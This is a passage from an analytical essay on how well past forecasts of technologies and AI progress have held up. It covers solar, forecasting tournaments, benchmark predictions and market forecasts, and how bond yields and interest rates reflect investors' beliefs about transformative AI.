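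For 2025 the same formula gives a central forecast of $0.25 and a range of $0.05 to $1.23. Wholesale prices in China that year were around $0.10, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. This was within the range, but the central forecast was more than three times too high, no better than many commercial forecasts. A buyer of a market report that gave only the $0.25 figure would have had no warning that an error this large was quite likely.

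Experts have tended to give forecast ranges that are too narrow. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies, and those of trend models starting from past dates, with actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges were better at capturing them, but every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. The experts' ranges for 2030 were again generally narrower than the models', which is hard to justify given the experts' record.

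Six technologies and one outcome year are not much evidence, since a single surprise could affect several of the technologies. But earlier forecasts erred in the opposite direction, underestimating the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades, according to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite.

Forecasts of how much solar power people would install were much worse than forecasts of its price. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected 244 GW by 2030, according to The Economist in 2024. The world reached that level in 2016, 14 years earlier than forecast, and had more than 2,000 GW by the end of 2025. Even the campaign group Greenpeace forecast only 921 GW for 2030. The IEA's figure came from a scenario in which governments kept their existing policies, so it was not quite a prediction,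 but planners often used such scenarios as predictions.

A crude trend line would have been more accurate than the IEA's forecast. Capacity had been growing by nearly 40% a year since 2000, and 40% annual growth from 2009 would have produced about 2,600 GW by 2023, a little under twice the actual 1,419 GW. The steady growth needed to reach the IEA's figure for 2030 would have produced only 110 GW by 2023, about one-thirteenth of the actual capacity.

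The solar industry's own short-range forecasts were more accurate. In the central cases of its yearly outlooks, SolarPower Europe, a trade association, expected companies and households to install 341 GW in 2023 and 544 GW in 2024. They installed 447 GW and 597 GW, which gives outcome ratios of 1.31 and 1.10. A trend line that continued the previous year's growth rate would have been about as accurate for 2023, but for 2024 it would have given 836 GW, 40% too high. In this case, a forecaster with commercial interests improved on the trend line for 2024 by correctly expecting growth to slow after an exceptional year.

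### Forecasting tournaments on AI

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for questions with fixed wording and dates, and the organisers score the forecasts once the answers are known. This avoids two of the problems with commercial forecasts, because nobody has to interpret vague claims afterwards or decide which forecasts to remember.

The forecasting website Metaculus ran an AI Progress Tournament with cash prizes. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias because errors in different categories cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

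The forecasts were only slightly more accurate than chance. About 70% scored better than a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Forecasts that were too high missed by a lot, with the true figure more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of the predicted distribution than between there and the median. Prieto points out that some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress. One was about a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

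The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, some of them experts on the risks in question and others "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to come due, out of 172. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

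| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A single result like these would prove little, because events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten. Four results in the same direction are more worrying, although they are not independent, since all four resulted from the same advances in language models.

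The same people expected too much of climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, giving outcome ratios of about 0.03 and 0.02. The forecasters were therefore not cautious about technology in general. Carbon removal needed expensive plants and somebody to pay for them, while AI companies could improve a benchmark score by training a better model.

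Individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

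### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since recruited a standing panel of 339 experts, including leading computer scientists and economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). A group of superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

The median expert thought that AI would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. AI had reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The outcome ratio of 1.25 understates the error because no score can exceed 100%. The timing error is a better measure, as AI passed the forecast score more than four years early.

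A forecast about programming failed even sooner. The median expert surveyed in late 2025 expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader of that post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so a little luck could have changed the score substantially. That would not explain the whole gap, since the model solved five problems and 14% is about two.

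Forecasters in another survey came much closer. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results.

| Benchmark | Score when forecasters answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
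| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% to 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Most of the AI Digest's respondents had found the survey through its newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. These beliefs may have helped them, since the expert panel's forecasts were lower. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had expected 40% by the end of 2025. But respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did no better in the survey than those who expected them later.

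Even this optimistic group expected only about half the revenue that leading AI companies achieved, in line with the other forecasts of AI revenue since 2022. It also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Todd gives a technical reason for his own low forecasts. He had treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equal to a rise from 2% to 4%. On the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is closer to a rise from 10% to nearly 20%. Anyone extending a trend in benchmark scores has to choose a scale, and a straight line through the percentages will usually be too low in the early years.

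### Company leaders against the forecasters

Todd also compares groups of forecasters over 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and that experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. He thinks a reader would have done well to expect the company heads' predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months.

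If that is right, the AI company leaders, who had the most to gain from optimism, were closer to the truth than a panel with excellent forecasting records and nothing to sell. The leaders could see unreleased models and their own research plans. But the comparison is informal, because the leaders chose what to predict and how to word it, while the panel answered questions set by others. Todd had also argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he had some reason to welcome the result. Even under his rule, Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code still fails on its natural reading, at least on the figures for late 2025.

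### Predictions of human-level AI

Expert predictions of human-level AI are the closest match to commercial forecasts of advanced AI, and the hardest to score. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates differed by many decades, and the most common prediction was that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' predictions and from older predictions that had already failed.

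The finding about experts rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had apparently misread a column showing which predictions relied on expert judgement, so an expert who used a model or an argument could be counted as a non-expert. The collection therefore can't show whether expertise improves predictions.

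The predicted dates in the collection still disagree widely, and since human-level AI can arrive only once, most of them must be wrong. But the collection is narrow because it includes only people who chose to publish a date, and those who thought the question unanswerable had less reason to publish one. Most of the dates were still in the future in 2012, so nobody could calculate a typical timing error from them.

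Mathematics provides a more recent test of long-range expert opinion. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert on their panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. This is consistent with the panel's forecast, which gave the event better than even odds, but few members can have expected it so soon. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about AI, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

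People who forecast accurately over short periods may not be the ones to trust on longer-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

### A direct test

None of these studies or tournaments scored market research firms against an alternative on the same questions. Among commercial forecasts, Business Week's industry outlooks beat naive benchmarks, but stock analysts' recent forecasts of AI spending mostly did not. Meng and colleagues compared two methods fairly, but their experts were not commercial forecasters.

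In a proper test, researchers would first collect every market forecast that a dozen firms published in a given year, along with the firms' definitions, before anyone knew the outcomes. They would then get forecasts on the same questions from a panel of forecasters and a trend model, both limited to information available when the firms published. An independent body would have to measure the outcomes, since firms revise both their definitions and their estimates of past sales.

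The researchers would score each forecast by the absolute value of the logarithm of its outcome ratio, and would separately count markets that never appeared. Most firms publish a single figure, so the researchers would mainly compare it with the middle of the panel's range. Asking the firms for ranges as well would show whether they know how uncertain their forecasts are.

The test would need many separate markets. If one method's error were smaller by 0.2 on average on this logarithmic scale, and the difference typically varied by 0.6 from one market to the next, researchers would need about 70 independent markets for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. Seventy forecasts of AI spending would not be enough, because one boom would make most of them wrong in the same direction.

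Researchers could already compare the trend model with forecasts in old press releases by running it on data from before each forecast. People can't be tested this way because they know what happened. AI forecasters have the same problem with any event that appears in their training data.

For new questions, though, AI has made such a test much cheaper. Hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), while AI systems now match the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but the margin was not statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). It is less clear how well such systems would forecast the size of a market five years ahead. A test that began in 2027 could score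 the one-year forecasts in 2028, but it could not score the standard five-year ones until 2032.

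## How far the past record applies to forecasts of advanced AI

Anyone judging a forecast for 2030 today has to do so before the forecasters have been properly tested, and so has to decide how much weight to give the past record. That depends on whether the forecast is about spending, revenue, economic growth or what AI can do.

### What the current forecasts measure

The best-known forecasts concern the whole economy. In 2017 PwC estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to world output in 2030, or about 14%. It expected $6.6 trillion of this to come from higher productivity and the rest from people buying more and better products. A year later McKinsey put the gain by 2030 at about $13 trillion. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years.

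PwC's forecast amounts to about 1 percentage point of extra growth a year, McKinsey's to 1.2 and Goldman Sachs's to 0.7. American productivity growth rose by about 1.5 points as the internet spread, so all three were forecasting an effect roughly similar in size to the internet's. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) considers AI that raises world growth to 30% a year, about ten times its usual rate. An economy growing that fast would gain PwC's 14% in six months. If advanced AI arrives well before 2030 and has the effects that Chow and colleagues consider, all three forecasts will be far too low.

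There is a little early evidence on PwC's figure. Workers surveyed by mid-2026 said AI had made them 2.2% more productive in total, up from 1.6% a year earlier, according to *AI弹药远远还没耗尽* (Long, 2026), a Chinese news report on Goldman Sachs's research. If the gain kept growing at that pace, it would be just under 5% in 2030, compared with about 6% in the productivity part of PwC's forecast. But workers may misjudge their own productivity, and the survey leaves out the consumer gains that make up most of PwC's total.

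Banks and research firms now mostly forecast spending. In September 2026 Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American cloud companies to spend $1.2 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027 (East Money, *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元*, 2026). The research firm TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion from nine companies, four of them Chinese (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). Morgan Stanley expects about $1.6 trillion from eight companies, although the headline of the article cited here mentions only four (Insider Monkey, *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion*, 2026). Goldman Sachs also expects global AI investment to rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027*, 2026).

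These forecasts predict how much companies will spend to build AI, so they could all come true even if the AI disappoints. Goldman Sachs estimated that the five American companies would need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue over the next few years to break even.

AI companies have forecast both their revenue and AI's abilities. The New York Times reported that the 2024 documents containing OpenAI's revenue projection for 2025 also projected $100 billion for 2029. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 67% a year from its actual 2025 level to reach that figure. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. That October OpenAI set itself the goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

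| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 2017 | Up to $15.7 trillion in 2030 | World output |
| McKinsey | 2018 | About $13 trillion by 2030 | World output |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | 7% over ten years | World output |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $100 billion in 2029 | Its own revenue |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI on a par with Nobel winners by early 2027 | Ability |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 (a goal) | Ability |
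| Goldman Sachs | September 2026 | $1.2 trillion in 2027 | Spending by five companies |
| TrendForce | October 2026 | Over $1.5 trillion in 2027 | Spending by nine companies |
| Morgan Stanley | November 2026 | About $1.6 trillion in 2027 | Spending by eight companies |

The two forecasts of ability are the closest in subject to forecasts of advanced AI, but they will be hard to score because neither has an agreed test. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper on Anthropic's website, avoids this problem by comparing possible futures under different assumptions, without predicting which will happen.

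### Reference class forecasting

The usual way to apply a past record to a new case is reference class forecasting, which grew out of Daniel Kahneman's work with Amos Tversky and later with Dan Lovallo. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the distinction behind it, between taking the "inside view", which means estimating what will happen from the details of one project, and taking the "outside view", which means looking at how similar projects turned out.

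Kahneman's own example was a school textbook on decision making. His team guessed that writing it would take about two years. Then one member, a curriculum expert, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) turned this idea into a procedure for large construction projects. The forecaster collects similar past projects, works out how far their costs or completion dates differed from the plans, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. Flyvbjerg has described its first practical use, on British transport projects. Planners estimated that one Edinburgh tram line would have a basic cost of £255 million. Four out of five comparable rail projects had overrun by no more than 57%, so the city needed £400 million to have an 80% chance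 of staying within budget.

Edinburgh eventually spent £776 million on a tram with a different route, so even the outside view, which bases forecasts on similar past projects, can be too optimistic. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) cites research showing that overruns of 50% are common in large infrastructure projects. But planners at least have many finished railways and roads to compare with their own projects.

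Past forecasts of markets for new technologies are a usable reference class for forecasts of AI revenue and spending. The reference class for forecasts of economic growth is much smaller, because it includes only technologies that whole economies adopted, such as steam power, electricity and computers. The nearest precedent for growth of 30% a year is the Industrial Revolution, when growth also sped up roughly tenfold. For forecasts of AI's abilities, the natural reference class is past predictions of what machines would do by a given date. Researchers made most of those predictions, so the record of business and investor forecasts provides little evidence about them.

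The choice of reference class can also predetermine the forecast. According to Long, in June 2026 Goldman Sachs based its main forecast for 2027, then $1.1 trillion, on the railway and car booms, assuming that the increase in AI infrastructure investment would reach 2% to 3% of national output, as in those booms. Railways and cars are famous because they became enormous, so a class containing only those two leaves out technologies that attracted investment and then faded.

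The inside view has its own weakness when a forecast depends on many steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will do most human work for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions, including cheap robots, enough chips and no war that derails progress, and gave each a probability of between 16% and 95%, assuming the earlier ones had been met. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.4%.

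The result is very sensitive to small changes in the step probabilities. Ten steps with a probability of 58% each would also give about 0.4%, but ten at 75% would give 6% and ten at 90% would give 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always produces low odds, but defend their estimates. Their definition is also strict, since AI that outperformed people but cost too much would not count. They still expected "stunning advancements" in AI over the same period.

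### Whether the old errors carry over

Many of the organisations now forecasting AI also forecast earlier technologies. Gartner, Forrester, McKinsey and PwC still rely on companies' stated plans and estimates of current sales, and they still sell research or advice to companies with a stake in the forecasts.

The past record is a good reason to expect forecasts of advanced AI to have errors of a similar size, but a weak reason to expect those errors to be in the same direction. Forrester's forecasts were far too low for internet users and far too high for online shopping. OpenAI's first revenue projections were too low, even though it was raising money and had an incentive to project high revenue.

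Five technologies are also too few to establish a general bias. Typical ratios of outcome to forecast were about 2.8 for the 1995 forecasts of mobile subscribers, 0.4 for online shopping, 0.2 for expert systems, 1.0 for analysts' forecasts of drug sales and 1.4 for AI spending and revenue since 2022. The geometric mean of these ratios is 0.8, so a typical forecast was slightly too high. But the 95% confidence interval for the true mean runs from about 0.2 to 2.9, so commercial forecasts of new technologies might normally be anywhere from five times too high to three times too low. The thousands of individual forecasts behind those figures don't narrow the range much, because forecasts of the same technology tend to have similar errors.

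Judging forecasters by their famous failures can make them look worse than they are. The Austrian drug forecasts avoid this bias because companies had to submit them before anyone knew which drugs would succeed. The shares of drugs that sold less than half or more than twice the forecast amount imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 in log10 units, so a typical error was a factor of about three, even though the forecasts looked only three years ahead.

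Commercial forecasts have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low, so it would be a mistake simply to cut every AI forecast in half. Errors in both directions still make a forecast unreliable, which justifies a wider range around its figure and less weight on it when a more accurate forecast is available.

The most serious objection is that AI may speed up its own development. The economist Korinek describes feedback loops in which AI automates AI research, which produces better AI and then faster research. Phones and drugs did little to speed up their own development, so the record of forecasts about them might be a poor guide to AI.

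The speed of AI progress depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that AI's abilities, on some scale, double in one year. If every later doubling also takes a year, ten doublings, or a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take ten years. They would take about four and a half years if each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, and 26 years if each took 20% longer because the easy discoveries come first. The first doubling takes a year in all three cases, so observing it would not reveal which path AI is on.

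Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, yet chips improved at a fairly steady rate while research teams grew, which is a reason not to assume that feedback always leads to acceleration. But engineers were still doing much of the work, so the example cannot show what would happen if AI did nearly all of it. The feedback objection is therefore strongest for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and for growth forecasts that depend on those abilities. It is weaker for forecasts of revenue in the next year or two, because customers still have to decide to buy, and their decisions were a major source of error in past forecasts.

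### Weighting a commercial forecast

A reader can combine two conflicting forecasts according to how accurate each kind has been. Suppose a research firm forecasts an AI market of $1 trillion and a trend model forecasts $300 billion. Suppose also that past errors had a standard deviation of 0.6 in log10 units for forecasts like the firm's and 0.3 for those like the model's. About two-thirds of forecasts like the firm's would then have been within a factor of four of the actual value, and about two-thirds of those like the model's within a factor of two.

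If neither forecast is biased and their errors are independent, the best weight for each is inversely proportional to the variance of its errors (the square of their standard deviation).

- The firm's forecast gets 1/0.36, or 2.8, and the model's gets 1/0.09, or 11.1. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8.
- The logarithms of the two forecasts are 3.00 and 2.48, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 3.00 + 0.8 × 2.48, or 2.58.
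- Converting back gives 10^2.58, or about $380 billion.

The combined forecast has a standard deviation of 0.27, only slightly smaller than that of the model alone. Its 95% range runs from about $110 billion to $1,300 billion, so the firm's figure is still possible.

Forecasts often share sources. Both might rely on the same estimate of current sales or the same companies' spending plans. If their errors have a correlation of c, the weight on the firm's forecast becomes

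w = (s₂² − c × s₁ × s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2c × s₁ × s₂),

where s₁ is the firm's standard deviation and s₂ the model's. The table shows how this changes the answer, and what happens if the firm's forecasts have a known bias that the reader corrects first.

| Assumption | Weight on the firm's forecast | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and unbiased | 0.20 | $380 billion |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 0.13 | $350 billion |
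| Correlation of 0.5 | 0 | $300 billion |
| Correlation of 0.8 | −0.33 | $200 billion |
| Independent, but the firm's forecasts are usually 2.5 times too high | 0.20 | $320 billion |
| Independent, but the firm's forecasts are usually 2.8 times too low | 0.20 | $470 billion |
| Independent, unbiased and equally accurate | 0.50 | $550 billion |

If the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is 0.5, the firm's forecast adds nothing. At 0.8 it gets a negative weight, and the combined figure is lower than either forecast. This happens because, if both forecasts usually err in the same direction and the firm's errs by more, an unusually high figure from the firm suggests that the model's forecast is also too high. Nobody knows the correlation well enough to rely on this, so it is safer to set a negative weight to zero.

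The two bias corrections, which use the typical errors for online shopping and mobile phones, move the answer in opposite directions, and a reader in 2026 has no firm basis for choosing between them. The standard deviation of 0.6 is easier to defend, since drug forecasts had a standard deviation of about 0.5 and markets for wholly new products are probably harder to predict. The trend model's standard deviation of 0.3 is only an assumption, and justifying it would require testing a real model on past data.

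The method also assumes that the possible outcomes form a single cluster, but advanced AI could create a second, much higher one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2035 and brings AI revenue of $20 trillion a year, and a 90% chance that it doesn't and revenue is $400 billion. The average is about $2.4 trillion, which is far from the revenue in either case. It is better to estimate the chance of advanced AI separately, then forecast the market with and without it. The record of market forecasts helps mainly with the forecast without advanced AI.

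### What interest rates imply

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look for evidence about advanced AI in government bonds, concentrating on the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate. In an earlier essay, they argued that a technology this unprecedented has no good reference class, but that investors' combined judgement can serve as an outside view instead.

The standard formula is

r = ρ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, g is the expected growth of consumption and γ is how strongly people want to keep their consumption steady. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, which raises ρ. Both the hopes and the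 fears about advanced AI should therefore push rates up.

Share prices are harder to interpret because shares would be worthless if AI caused extinction. Even if AI went well, the profits might go to privately held companies or governments, and higher interest rates would reduce the present value of future profits.

Chow and colleagues calculated how much higher 30-year real interest rates would have been at the end of 2022 if investors had held various beliefs. They assumed that transformative AI had a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year.

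| Investors' belief | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual American rate was 1.6%. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put it at 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. The rise since 2022 is about what the model predicts for a 20% chance by 2043. That match means little, because Halperin attributes much of the increase since the pandemic to central banks fighting inflation. He also thinks technology companies are already pushing rates up by borrowing to build data centres.

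Halperin thinks the evidence shows that investors do not expect growth of 30%, or even 10%, in the near future, but that an expectation of 5% would be hard to detect. The extra percentage point that PwC forecasts would be even harder to detect, so bond prices can't confirm or refute the consultancies' forecasts.

Real interest rates tend to be higher when expected growth is higher, but the link is loose. Chow and colleagues found that, for inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 percentage points higher. Expected growth explained only about a quarter of the variation in those rates, and no more than a tenth of the variation in their changes over time. None of the data come from an economy growing at close to 30% a year.

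Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point. If AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, such as cures for ageing, people might still save for the future even if they expect to be rich. Rates could also stay low if people mainly care about how they compare with their neighbours, or if AI makes future incomes much more uncertain.

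Even if interest rates reveal what investors expect, investors may be wrong. Chow and colleagues answer that anyone who knew they were wrong could make a fortune by betting against long-term bonds, since a 3-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of some bond funds by 60%. But the bet could lose money for years before it paid off, as bets against technology shares did in the late 1990s. Investors who expected to die before it paid off would also have no reason to make it. Investors did not foresee the internet's profits accurately, and nothing suggests that they will foresee those of advanced AI any better.

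### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi tested whether investors respond to AI news. In the paper's 2026 revision, they examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures.

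Yields fell, although standard theory predicts that they should rise on news of faster progress. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this was chance, the researchers randomly moved the release dates within each year 5,000 times. The fall was larger than chance would easily explain over the 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.04, after allowing for the number of bonds tested), but not over 30 days (p = 0.13).

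They then divided the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus changed afterward. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier after 17 releases and later after 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that seemed to signal faster progress. This makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI rather than to something else happening at the same time, although 17 events is a small sample.

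Under a simple version of the standard model, each release would have either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to a 1.5-point fall in expected growth or a 3-point fall in the yearly chance. Andrews and Farboodi consider these figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

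Other economists have proposed explanations in which investors expect AI to succeed. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern. Another possibility is that AI enriches people who save much of their income and want safe places to put it. The bond investor PIMCO, in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, thinks demand for safe assets could keep rates down for some years even if AI eventually raises growth.

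Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca show how much predicted interest rates depend on who gains from AI. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households expect their share of AI's income to depend on their wealth when it arrives, so they compete to save, and one-year interest rates have to rise to between 10% and 16%. In his later model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. A low interest rate could mean that investors doubt advanced AI is coming, or that they expect it and fear for their own incomes.

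The type of release also seems to affect bond yields. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell when companies released models they kept under their own control, but rose when they released models anyone could download and run. Investors may care as much about who will profit from AI as about how soon it will arrive, and bond yields alone cannot separate the two.
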